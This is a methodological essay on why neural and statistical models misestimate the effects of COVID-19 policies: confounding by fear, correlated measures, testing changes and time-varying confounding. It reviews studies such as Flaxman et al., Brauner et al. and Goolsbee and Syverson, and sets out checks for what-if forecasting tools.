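*Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories* (Jalloh, Zeebari and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly governments responded to the epidemic by relating weekly cases and deaths to the stringency index a week later, adjusting for national income and health spending. Between March and August 2020, each extra death per 100,000 people was associated with a 2.1-point increase in the index. The increase was 1.3 points in the following half-year and 0.7 between March and August 2021. The association with cases was much weaker, at 0.11 points per extra case in the first period and 0.02 in the other two.

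The authors make no causal claim, and they lacked data on hospital capacity, which probably influenced many government decisions. Still, the drop from 2.1 to 0.7 matters for forecasting. A model trained on 2020 data learns from governments that reacted to deaths about three times as strongly as they did a year later, so part of what it learned about policy and cases no longer holds.

The same pattern appears among US states. Callaway and Li (2021), in *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic*, grouped the states by when they ordered people to shelter in place. The first eight, which acted between 19 and 23 March 2020, averaged 115 cases per million people on 21 March, while the ten that never issued an order averaged 52. By 25 April the averages were 4,702 and 1,918.

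Economists often evaluate a policy with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that didn't. This works badly for an epidemic, because a place that starts with twice as many cases as another will add twice as many new cases even if both grow at the same rate. Callaway and Li ran four common versions of the method on these states. Two suggested that the orders increased cases, while the two that allowed each state its own straight-line trend suggested that the orders reduced them. All four looked fine in the usual check on data from before the orders, so that check couldn't show which to believe.

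Giving each region its own baseline level doesn't make a learned policy effect causal. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (Gauthier, 2021) shows that in a compartmental model, even a constant difference in transmission rates between two regions produces a gap in cases that changes over time. In the paper's simulated epidemics, two-way fixed effects models could still find a statistically significant effect for a policy that did nothing, even with randomly timed policies and every infection observed. A forecasting model that represents the differences between countries by a constant has the same weakness.

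The sign of a learned policy effect can depend on whether the model is given the average level of a country's stringency index or its rise during a wave. Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer (2022), in *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust*, measured how fast daily cases per person fell after each peak in more than 150 countries up to December 2020. Countries with a higher average index recovered more slowly (a rank correlation of −0.24), but countries that raised their index more when a wave struck recovered faster (+0.47).

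One possible reason for the negative correlation is public trust. Where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted", cases fell faster after a peak and governments kept a lower average stringency. A model without a measure of trust could attribute slow recoveries to strict policy when they had more to do with low trust. The positive correlation may also be confounded. Countries whose peak came later in the year had raised their stringency index much less, and when Lenton and colleagues added the date of the peak to their model of recovery in cases, the rise in stringency dropped out of the model.

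### Measures introduced together

A model also can't separate the effects of measures that governments always introduce together. Suppose every government closed schools and workplaces on the same day, and the two closures together cut daily growth by 0.10. Separate effects of −0.05 and −0.05, −0.10 and 0, or −0.30 and +0.20 would fit the data equally well. All three give identical forecasts as long as the measures coincide, and which one a neural network learns may depend on its random starting weights.

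Real measures overlap less than this. If two measures have a correlation of $r$, the variance of each estimated effect in a linear model is larger than it would be for uncorrelated measures by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

For two measures with correlation $r$, the variance inflation factor is only 1.3 at $r=0.47$, but 5.3 at $r=0.9$ and 50 at $r=0.99$. *Assessing the effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission in Spain*, which covers August 2020 to January 2021, reports an average correlation of 0.47 between pairs of measures. Some pairs could still be much more strongly correlated than that, and according to the study, simultaneous changes may distort its estimates for single measures.

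In some versions of the 130-country regression, Liu and colleagues found that closing public transport, ordering people to stay at home and tracing contacts were each associated with a higher $R_t$. Their explanation is that when the regression overestimates the effects of other measures introduced at about the same time, it compensates by linking these three to a higher $R_t$. The G7 network's association between British school closures and more cases may have a similar cause.

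Better estimates need places that adopted the same measure at different times. Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2020), in *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic*, compared US states in the spring of 2020. Nearly all states closed their schools at about the same time, and the estimated effect of school closures on weekly growth ranged from zero to −0.6, a very large effect, depending on the specification. States introduced mask mandates for employees at more varied times, and the estimated effect of those mandates was much more stable.

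Few researchers used such differences. *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19* (Banholzer, Lison and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 285 analyses from 248 studies. Only 47 used variation both over time and between populations, and 125 followed a single population over time. More than half drew causal conclusions without calling them causal, for example by writing that measures "reduced transmission".

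### People who stayed at home anyway

People are usually already frightened when a lockdown begins, and frightened people stay at home. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses to separate the effect of fear from that of lockdown orders. Visits fell by about 60% between early March and mid-April 2020, and much of the fall came before most of the orders.

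In Goolsbee and Syverson's study, a simple regression suggested that local shelter-in-place orders cut visits to businesses by about half. Adding the number of local COVID-19 deaths reduced the estimate by a quarter. The estimated effect fell to about 7% when they compared businesses in the same commuting zone and the same week but on different sides of a border. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, but neighbouring Davenport, Iowa, wasn't. Customers on both sides faced much the same outbreak and read the same news, so the comparison removes most of the influence of fear.

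By this comparison, the orders explain only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell. That doesn't show that lockdowns hardly affected infections, because visits to shops leave out schools, offices and private parties. An order in Illinois may also have made people in Iowa more careful, in which case the border comparison understates its effect.

Chernozhukov and colleagues attribute more to policy. They estimate that policies explain over half of the fall in visits to workplaces, shops and public transport, and that people's response to news about the epidemic explains the rest. Their estimate covers several policies, including school and business closures, while the 7% is for shelter-in-place orders alone. The two studies also control for fear in different ways. Even on the higher estimate, a forecasting model that credits the whole fall in movement to policy would overestimate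 policy's effect by roughly a factor of two.

Their framework also shows what goes wrong when a forecaster adds mobility data. Leaving out the other variables and the error terms, let $P$ be policy, $I$ information about the epidemic, $B$ behaviour and $Y$ the later growth in cases:

$$B=\beta P+\gamma I,\qquad Y=\alpha B+\pi P+\mu I$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y=(\alpha\beta+\pi)P+(\alpha\gamma+\mu)I$$

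The full effect of policy is $\alpha\beta+\pi$, where $\alpha\beta$ is the effect through behaviour and $\pi$ is the direct effect, such as masks blocking the virus. A model without information $I$ includes some of the effect of information in its estimate of the policy effect, because governments and the public react to the same news. A model that receives both policy $P$ and behaviour $B$ learns only $\pi$ for policy, because $B$ already accounts for the effect through behaviour.

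Chernozhukov and colleagues found that every policy except mask mandates worked through behaviour. A model with both policy and behaviour as inputs could therefore learn that a stay-at-home order does almost nothing, even if the order works well. In the US studies by Wang and colleagues, the models with mobility and some policies as inputs had the lowest forecast errors. If someone used such a model to estimate what would happen without the order, but left mobility at its recorded level, the forecast would change little.

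### Testing, vaccination and variants

Expanded testing can inflate the estimated transmission rate and distort a learned policy effect. If new infections stay constant while a country raises the share it detects from 20% to 30% over two weeks, reported cases grow by 2.9% a day. If the government also imposes a lockdown in those two weeks, the training data will contain restrictions followed by rising cases.

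The $R_t$ estimates that Liu and colleagues used rely on the assumption that the share of infections detected stays constant. Better detection could therefore have hidden real declines in $R_t$ and made some effective measures appear not to work. Liu and colleagues found only weak evidence that testing and contact tracing work, perhaps because both reveal more cases while reducing transmission. Because more testing can reveal more cases, Chernozhukov and colleagues included growth in the number of tests in their model of cases. The OxCGRT testing code is a poor substitute for that variable because it records who is eligible for a test, not how many people take one.

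Vaccination and new variants distort the learned effect of policy on cases in opposite directions. In 2021, governments relaxed restrictions as more people were vaccinated, which makes relaxing look safer than it would have been a year earlier. When Omicron spread, many places had lighter restrictions than in 2020, so the large waves that followed make light restrictions look more dangerous. A model trained on both periods averages the two distortions, and nobody can say in advance which is larger. The G7 network's inputs included vaccination data but no data on variants.

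### Why earlier policy levels are only a partial answer

Using the policy level from a week or two earlier doesn't remove confounding, because whatever made the government act then may still be driving cases today. The lag does rule out direct reverse causation, as forecasters often point out, because today's cases can't have caused last week's decision. Models need a lag anyway because measures take time to work.

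In the worked example, suppose the model uses only the lockdown status from ten days ago, and the lockdown has its full effect after ten days. If the underlying growth rate never changes in that time, the model learns the same +0.02 as before. If there is a 10% chance that the rate has switched between slow and fast, it learns −0.004, and if the chance is 20%, it learns −0.028. It recovers the true −0.10 only if the chance is 50%, which is unrealistic because the underlying growth rate ten days ago would then be no help in predicting today's.

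This problem is familiar in economics and political science. *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky, 2017) shows that lagging a variable only moves the channel through which the bias enters. The method requires "no dynamics among unobservables", which means that hidden causes must not persist over time, and data can't test this assumption. *On the Practice of Lagging Variables To Avoid Simultaneity* also shows that estimates based on lagged variables stay biased however much data there is.

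Giving the model recent cases along with lagged policy helps, because recent cases reveal some of the persistent growth. The effect it learns then falls somewhere in the middle of the earlier table, but the forecaster doesn't know in which row.

Governments and the public also look ahead. If ministers lock down because they expect a surge, the policy responds to cases that aren't yet in any data, and a longer lag doesn't help. If people stay at home a week before the order, infections start to fall a week early. A forecaster who picks the lag that fits best may then choose one that is too short and credit the order with the effect of earlier caution. Liu and colleagues found no clear best lag for all countries combined. They used lags of 1, 5 and 10 days, and the estimated effects changed with the lag.

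A more careful design uses only policies recorded before the outcome period begins. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* does this for 130 countries and finds lower death rates where governments closed schools and workplaces earlier or more strictly. Unobserved factors that change over time may still confound the result, according to the study.

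### What training on similar policies takes away

Confounding would be easier to overcome if governments facing similar outbreaks had often made different choices. Grouping countries by policy removes many of the cases where they did.

If the model in the worked example is trained only on countries that locked down in every fast outbreak and never in a slow one, its data contain only slow outbreaks without a lockdown, which grow by 0.05 a day, and fast outbreaks with one, which grow by 0.15. The model can forecast both perfectly. The gap of 0.10 is the 0.20 of faster spread minus the 0.10 reduction from the lockdown, but the model cannot separate these two effects from these data, even if it is given the underlying growth rate.

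If the model attributes the whole gap to the outbreak, it predicts growth of 0.15 for a hypothetical fast outbreak without a lockdown, when the true growth is 0.25. After two weeks, the real daily count would be more than three times the forecast.

Few groups of countries are that uniform, but a strong resemblance does similar damage. For a yes-or-no policy, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

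$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent examples of one kind of outbreak, $p$ is the share of them with the policy and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If governments lock down in 80% of fast outbreaks, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16. If a similar-policy group does so in 98%, it is 0.02, and the model needs about eight times as much data for an equally precise estimate.

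A group the size of Qatar's, with 17 countries, supplies 408 country-weeks over 24 weeks, of which about 200 might be in fast outbreaks. If 80% of those 200 were under lockdown, about 40 would show what happens without one, compared with only four if 98% were.

Even data from every country contain less policy variation than the number of countries suggests. Lenton and colleagues found that most governments kept their restrictions near the maximum while cases were falling, although the speed of the fall differed enormously. Jalloh and colleagues report that between September 2020 and February 2021, countries lacked a public information campaign on only 0.3% of days, so a model trained on data from that period cannot learn what ending a campaign would do.

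Data on combinations of measures are even scarcer. The nine indicators in the stringency index allow 129,600 combinations of levels. Three years of data from 17 countries contain about 18,600 country-days, which could cover at most about 14% of the combinations if every day were different. Actual coverage is lower because governments kept the same settings for weeks. Opening one sector and leaving the others unchanged, as in the Qatar what-if queries, easily produces a combination that the model has seen rarely or never. The network still returns a forecast, with no sign that it is extrapolating.

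Training on countries with similar policies can also reduce confounding from differences in trust, wealth or testing, if those countries are alike in these ways too. But it would be better to match countries on such characteristics directly and let their policies differ. Callaway and Li recommend comparing places that adopted a measure with places that didn't, where their epidemics were in the same state beforehand. A forecaster who groups countries by policy discards most of those comparisons before training.

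## Ways of testing and correcting learned policy effects

Confounding was also a problem for statisticians who tried to measure the effects of lockdowns directly. Some checked their estimates by changing the data and assumptions, while others used methods designed to remove the confounding. Most of these checks and corrections also work with a neural network, so forecasters can use them when answering what-if queries.

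### A dispute about Sweden

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They worked backwards from deaths to infections and let $R_t$ change only on days when a government introduced a measure. In their model, each country had its own starting $R_t$, and each measure cut $R_t$ by the same percentage everywhere, except that the last measure a country introduced, usually the lockdown, also had an effect specific to that country.

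Average $R_t$ fell from about 3.8 to 0.66, and the model attributed nearly all of the fall to lockdown, which it estimated to cut $R_t$ by 81% (75% to 87%). The team then simulated an epidemic without measures by keeping $R_t$ at its starting value, and estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths. That is about 0.8% of the population of the 11 countries, so the simulated epidemic presumably infected most people. The team called the simulation illustrative, since people would have become more careful even without orders. The Belgian state nevertheless used the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, according to *The coronavirus response*.

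Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on the paper, objected that $R_t$ falls anyway as fewer people remain to be infected. This is true, but the effect was probably small. By the paper's estimate, at most 4% of the population had caught the virus, which would lower $R_t$ by about 4%.

*The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020) makes a more serious criticism. Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, and its last measure was a ban on public events. The model estimated that this ban cut $R_t$ by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries. Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model attributes the drop in $R_t$ to whichever measure came last, so they varied the Swedish dates within reason. Sweden limited gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 on 29 March, and it closed high schools and universities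 but not primary schools. Depending on how one codes the measures, the last was the events ban, the school closure or the advice on social distancing. Each time, the model attributed most of the drop to the last measure.

In their reply to the criticism, Flaxman and colleagues refitted several models, leaving out one country at a time. When a model assumed that each measure had the same effect in every country, the estimates depended heavily on whether Sweden was included. The estimates hardly changed in their published model or in one that partially pooled the effects of all measures. The estimated probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76% in the model with identical effects and 100% in the other two. Flaxman and colleagues agreed that no model could separate the effects of the measures using data from only one country, and recommended partial pooling for all measures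 in future.

Leaving out one country is a good check against a single odd dataset, but it only partly addresses the problem here. Sweden was the only direct evidence of what happens without a lockdown, and the country-specific term let the model fit that evidence without changing its estimate of the lockdown effect. Sweden relied on voluntary distancing, so Flaxman and colleagues accepted that the timing of mandatory measures probably can't fully explain the course of its epidemic. If voluntary distancing could bring $R_t$ below 1 there, it probably helped lower $R_t$ elsewhere too.

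The reply also included a test on simulated epidemics. The team kept the real dates of all measures in the 11 countries but invented their effects, giving one measure an average effect of 59% and the others 5%. They also added an influence on transmission that was hidden from the fitted model. Across 20 simulations per setting, the model recovered the invented effects. However, the hidden influence started at a random time, so it had no systematic link with the measures. This made the test much easier than the real case, in which fear of the virus rose in the same weeks as governments acted.

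*What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) reports Flaxman's argument that, by January 2021, there had been so many second and third lockdowns that their effects were visible to the naked eye. Repeated lockdowns make the effects of individual measures easier to estimate, because the measures overlap less when governments lift and reimpose them separately. But governments tend to lock down when a wave is high and people are already cautious, and a graph can't separate the effect of the lockdown from the effect of that caution.

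### More countries and more varied measures

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, extended the Flaxman model to 41 countries from January to May 2020. They used both cases and deaths, and two researchers independently entered the dates of every measure. The reproduction number in country $c$ is

$$R_{t,c}=R_{0,c}\prod_i \exp(-\alpha_{i,c}\,x_{i,t,c}),\qquad \alpha_{i,c}\sim\text{Normal}(\alpha_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

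where $x_{i,t,c}$ is 1 when measure $i$ is in force and 0 otherwise. The second formula is partial pooling, with the spread $\sigma_i$ estimated from the data.

| Measure | Reduction in $R_t$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
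| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

Because the effects multiply, a country that starts at $R_t=3.3$, closes its schools, universities and high-risk businesses, and limits gatherings to ten people would end up at $3.3\times0.62\times0.82\times0.58$, or about 0.97. This suggests that some countries could have stopped growth without a stay-at-home order. The 13% effect of such an order is consistent with the 81% for lockdown in the Flaxman model, because that model counted several of these measures as part of the lockdown.

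The team tested the estimates in two main ways. When they held out countries from the fitting, the model's forecasts for those countries were well calibrated for up to two months, meaning the stated uncertainty matched the actual errors. They also refitted the model under 206 alternative conditions, varying the delays, countries, measures and model structure. Closing schools and universities had a large effect (above 35%) in 96% of the conditions, and stay-at-home orders had a small effect (below 17.5%) in 96%. The estimate for closing high-risk businesses was less stable.

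A separate team reanalysed the same data with a similar model in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*. Its estimated effects were generally smaller, but their ranking was very similar.

These checks are much stronger than a low forecast error on one country, but they mostly show that the association is stable. A confounded effect can carry over to unseen countries if their governments reacted to outbreaks in the same way. Schools and universities closed at such similar times that the model can't separate their effects. The data for each country also stop when the government first lifted a measure, so the 38% doesn't measure how much reopening would raise $R_t$. Brauner and colleagues warn against using it that way because schools often reopened with smaller classes and distancing rules.

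### Hiding a measure from the model

The same group tested the modelling assumptions in more detail in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020). They compared eight versions of the model on data from 41 countries, with six held out for testing, and ran more than 600 conditions in total across their analyses.

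The most useful test for confounding removes one measure at a time from the data and refits the model. The removed measure still affected the epidemic, so it acts as a hidden cause with realistic timing. If the estimates for the other measures change sharply, the model is attributing to them effects they didn't cause. Sharma and colleagues summarised these changes by taking the standard deviation of each measure's estimate across the runs and averaging over the measures.

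Six of the eight versions included transmission noise, a random daily change in how fast infections grow. This noise lets a model leave part of a fall in transmission unexplained instead of attributing all of it to the measures. Adding noise improved the forecasts for held-out countries and made the estimates less sensitive to hidden measures, so the team dropped the two versions without it, one of which was the Flaxman model.

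A forecaster could run this test on any network with several policy inputs by retraining it with one input removed at a time and comparing the what-if forecasts. But the test covers only hidden causes that resemble recorded measures. Public fear, for example, may have coincided with all the measures at once, and removing one measure at a time doesn't reproduce that.

Sharma and colleagues also worked out what such an estimate means when a measure works differently in different settings. In a simplified version of the model with known $R_t$, the best-fitting effect of measure $i$ satisfies

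$$\exp(-\alpha_i)=\frac{\text{geometric mean of } R_{t,c}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted } R_{t,c}\text{ without measure } i}$$

with both averages taken only over the days and countries where the measure was in force. The estimate therefore describes the measure in the company it usually kept. In their data, stay-at-home orders almost always came on top of several other measures, so the estimate can't predict what an order would do by itself. The team advised against treating the effects as causal.

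### Searching for causes among German states

Causal feature selection asks a different question, which is whether a measure affects cases at all. Mastakouri and Schölkopf (2020), in *Causal analysis of Covid-19 spread in Germany*, applied an algorithm called SyPI to the 16 German states and 412 districts. For each state, the candidate causes were nine measures and the states that had reported cases earlier. SyPI accepts a candidate as a cause if it passes two tests, after adjusting for the previous day's cases in the target state and for the other series that influence them:

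1. The candidate's value today is related to the target's cases some days later.
2. The candidate's value yesterday tells us nothing more about those cases once we know its value today.

The second test is meant to expose hidden causes. Suppose alarming news, which nobody recorded, leads a state to close its schools and also makes people stay at home. If schools are closed today but were open yesterday, the news was probably bad. Yesterday's status then helps predict later cases even when we know today's status, so school closure fails the test.

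Mastakouri and Schölkopf compared SyPI with Lasso-Granger, a standard method that assumes no hidden causes. Lasso-Granger accepted almost every candidate, while SyPI was much more selective. Many of SyPI's district results make sense. Most of the 231 causes it found were neighbouring districts, and only 12% were neither near the target nor near a large airport. It also identified Tirschenreuth, a district where a large outbreak followed a beer festival, as a cause of cases in surrounding districts.

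The results for policies are less convincing. SyPI found that five measures mattered in Bavaria, including school closures, but none of the nine in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg. The second test may have little power here. A measure that a state switches on once has the same value yesterday and today on every day but one, so 87 days of data contain hardly any information about whether yesterday's value adds anything. Mastakouri and Schölkopf note that if governments adjusted measures to case numbers, this would violate an assumption of the method, which would then probably miss true causes. They recommended not using the findings to guide policy.

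*Econometric vs. Causal structure learning for time-series data* (2026) uses graphs of cause and effect learned from COVID-19 data to answer what-if queries. For each graph, it compares the chance of a bad outcome under low and high mobility. It also checks whether the data cover the query. The check passes only if unobserved situations make up at most 5% of the probability under both settings. Most neural what-if tools would benefit from a similar check.

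### Predicting the policy as well as the cases

Double machine learning estimates the size of an effect, and it can use any forecasting model as a component. Its idea is to compare surprises. If a government locks down when its circumstances made that unlikely, does growth then turn out lower than those circumstances implied? The full procedure is:

1. Choose the inputs $X$, which should include everything known before the decision that affects both the policy and later cases, such as recent cases, deaths and hospital admissions.
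2. Divide the countries into, say, five groups.
3. On four of the groups, train one model to predict the policy $D$ from $X$ and another to predict later growth $Y$ from $X$, without showing it the policy.
4. Apply both models to the fifth group and subtract the predictions from the true values, which gives the residuals $\tilde D$ and $\tilde Y$.
5. Repeat until every country has been in the fifth group.
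6. Estimate the effect as the slope of a line through the residuals:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum \tilde D\,\tilde Y}{\sum \tilde D^2}$$

Training on some countries and predicting on others is important because a flexible model can memorise its training data, which would make the residuals too small.

In the earlier example of 100 outbreaks, where a lockdown really cut daily growth by 0.10, suppose $X$ shows whether an outbreak is slow or fast. The policy model predicts a 20% chance of lockdown in slow outbreaks and 80% in fast ones. The growth model predicts daily growth of 0.03 in slow outbreaks and 0.17 in fast ones.

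| Outbreak | Lockdown | Number | Policy residual | Growth residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | no | 40 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Slow | yes | 10 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| Fast | no | 10 | −0.8 | 0.08 |
| Fast | yes | 40 | 0.2 | −0.02 |

The formula gives $-1.6/16 = -0.10$, which is the correct value. The 20 outbreaks in which governments made the less likely choice supply 80% of the denominator, so they largely determine the estimate. If the training countries all reacted to outbreaks in the same way, there would be no unexpected policy choices to compare.

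Double machine learning doesn't remove hidden confounding. If recent cases identify the right kind of outbreak only 95% of the time, it gives an estimate of −0.068, as an ordinary model would. Its advantage is that it is designed to estimate the policy effect directly, whereas a network trained for forecast accuracy may shrink the effect of its policy inputs or attribute it to recent cases. None of the forecasting models discussed so far used it.

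### When today's cases decide tomorrow's policy

The procedure above treats each policy decision separately, but a what-if query usually concerns a sequence of decisions. In a sequence, early cases are both a result of earlier policy and a cause of later policy, which statisticians call time-varying confounding. Ignoring the early cases leaves the policy effect confounded, while holding them fixed omits the part of the effect that works through them.

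The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986, solves this by going through the periods in order. For two periods with policies $a_1$ and $a_2$, early cases $y_1$ and final cases $Y$, it is

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}]=\sum_{y_1}E[Y\mid a_1,a_2,y_1]\;P(y_1\mid a_1)$$

The last factor is the probability of each early outcome given only the policy up to then. Averaging the epidemics that had both policies would instead use $P(y_1\mid a_1,a_2)$, which wrongly makes the probability of the early outcome depend on the later policy.

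Suppose that 100 places start without measures. After the first period, 50 have few cases and 50 have many. If nobody acts, places with few cases end with 100 and places with many end with 1,000, so the true average without measures is 550. But 45 of the places with many cases lock down. The remaining 55 places average only 182, because 50 of them had few cases. The g-formula uses the five places that had many cases and didn't lock down to represent all 50 such places. It therefore gives the outcomes of 100 and 1,000 equal weight and gets 550. If all 50 had locked down, this average could not be estimated from the data.

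Zhang and Crawford (2025), in *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations*, measured this error in a simulated SIR epidemic with an $R_0$ of 2, which started with 200 infected people in a population of one million and lasted 100 days. The government introduced a measure once cumulative infections passed a threshold, which Zhang and Crawford varied from 5% to 30% of the population. Without any measure, more than 75% of people would have caught the virus. Averaging only the simulated epidemics in which the government never acted gave at most 10%. An analyst who took that average as the result of doing nothing would conclude that the measure was hardly needed.

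Zhang and Crawford point out that compartmental models are a special case of the g-formula, but only if their compartments contain everything that influences both policy and infections. Modellers rarely discuss whether this condition holds. The same question applies to Qian and colleagues' Gaussian process model, which adjusts for fixed features of each country but has no input for public alarm.

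Researchers have also built neural networks for this problem, mostly for medicine, where doctors adjust treatment as a patient's condition changes, much as governments adjust restrictions. One common strategy, used by recurrent marginal structural networks, is to give more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their history. This imitates a trial in which treatment doesn't depend on the history. Another, used by counterfactual recurrent networks, is to learn a summary of the history that helps to predict the outcome but not the treatment. Such a summary may also lose information needed to adjust for confounding. *DeepBlip* (2025), a method for estimating effects over time, cites work on the resulting bias and an extension of double machine learning to sequences of treatments.

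These networks rely on assumptions that are harder to meet in an epidemic. The history must include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and each treatment must have some chance of occurring after each history. Usually, one patient's treatment must also not affect another patient, but infections cross borders. OxCGRT covers fewer than 200 countries, while a typical hospital database has far more patients.

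*Covariate-Adjusted Deep Causal Learning for Heterogeneous Panel Data Models* (2025) applies a neural method to OxCGRT data from 64 US and Canadian states and territories between April and December 2021. It estimates that without the policies, confirmed cases would have been 12.2% higher and deaths 34.6% higher. It adjusts for four policy indices averaged over the whole period, so they can't show how a government reacted to a particular wave. The estimated effect on deaths is also oddly large, nearly three times the effect on cases, given that the measures work by preventing infection, though undetected cases might explain some of the gap.

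### Epidemics with a known answer

Researchers can test a model's learned policy effects on a simulated epidemic because, unlike a real one, it can be rerun under a different policy. They write a simulator with a known policy effect, generate records like the real ones, train the model on those records alone, and compare its predictions under other policies with the simulator's results. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) applies this idea to general-purpose forecasting models, which must estimate each input's effect from the history they receive, without any training on the system they are forecasting.

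The result of a simulation test depends on how realistic the simulator is. If simulated governments act at random, a model that doesn't correct for confounding will look good. A useful simulator needs governments that react to cases, people who become careful without orders, and changes in testing.

Several neural epidemic models from 2026 offer what-if queries, and their checks vary in strength. In *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (2026), stronger simulated distancing in Bogotá produced lower peaks and fewer cases, as it had to, because the experiment represents distancing as a cut in the transmission rate. The paper presents this as an illustration and says that the true counterfactual is unavailable. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) shows a lower, later peak in hospital admissions under earlier vaccination and stricter mask rules. It argues correctly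 that a forecast of the epidemic's actual course can't answer a what-if question, but its example doesn't show that the model's answer is right.

*SL-BiLEM* (2026) estimates that, in a scenario based on the Diamond Princess cruise ship, acting seven days earlier would have cut total cases by 34.9%, and having no policy would have raised them by 184.3%. These percentages change with the assumed baseline transmission rate, but the ranking of the policies stays the same. The paper also reports that the model's estimates become less certain when a policy is introduced gradually, and that the model underestimates the benefit of further measures when people have already changed their behaviour as much as they are going to.

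*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tests its model's forecasts under the policies governments actually adopted, from 13 starting dates, before simulating alternative policies. A model that fails this check shouldn't be used for what-if questions, though a confounded model can still pass it.

*EpiWorld* compares several epidemic models, including EARTH and those of Qian et al. and Flaxman et al., with and without policy inputs. All receive the policy data in the same form, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But *EpiWorld* trains and runs its competing policy planners on the same learned epidemic model, so a planner can score well by exploiting that model's mistakes, as in the XPRIZE contest.

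### Borders and other natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the epidemic decides who gets a policy, as in the comparison of businesses on either side of the Illinois–Iowa border. Other natural experiments might come from a court that strikes down an order on legal grounds, or a school holiday that starts a week earlier in one region. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020*, Hunter, Colón-González and colleagues used a looser design, a quasi-experiment that compares groups of countries known to differ.

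Comparisons of neighbouring regions can test a what-if model. The forecaster gives the model both regions' case records, has it predict how much an order in one region would change cases there, and compares the prediction with the measured difference between the two. If the model predicts a 40% reduction and the border comparison suggests 10%, the discrepancy needs an explanation before anyone uses the model.

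The gap measured across a border also has errors, because neighbours infect each other. If an order cuts infections by 20% on one side, and by 5% on the other because commuters no longer catch the virus at work, the comparison shows a gap of only about 16%. *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) develops a neural method that estimates a policy's local effect and its effect on connected areas separately. Comparing regions further apart would reduce this problem, but such regions are also less alike.

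### What a what-if tool should show

A reasonable minimum, before a what-if tool informs a decision, would be:

- With the real policies as input, it forecasts later dates and unseen countries better than a no-change forecast and better than the same model without policy inputs.
- It recovers the true effect, within its stated uncertainty, in simulated epidemics where governments react to cases and people become careful on their own.
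- Its answer changes little when the developers remove a country, hide a measure or retrain from different random starting weights.
- It reports how many times governments in similar circumstances chose each policy in the query, and declines to answer when there are almost none.
- It agrees roughly with at least one natural experiment, and its predicted effects don't appear before reported cases could have changed.

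One objection to such testing is that governments in March 2020 couldn't wait for it. If each infection leads to 3.3 more after about five days, a two-week delay multiplies daily infections by almost 30. A minister who waited for a validated model would by default have chosen that delay, which was probably a bad decision.

This is a strong argument for acting early on the existing knowledge that the virus spreads through contact, but not for trusting a particular tool. Ministers could conclude without a neural network that closing nearly everything would reduce infections. They needed help with narrower questions, such as whether to reopen schools or restaurants first, where the estimates are least reliable. Reopening decisions also left more time for the checks above, most of which need only computing time and existing data. Soltesz and colleagues, for example, had submitted their criticism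 of the Flaxman model by mid-June 2020.

Governments could also have produced better evidence while they acted. A country that plans to reopen its schools over four weeks can randomize the order in which regions reopen. Reopening still takes four weeks, and comparing early and late regions gives an estimate of its effect that public fear and government reactions can't confound, although infections that cross between regions would still distort it.
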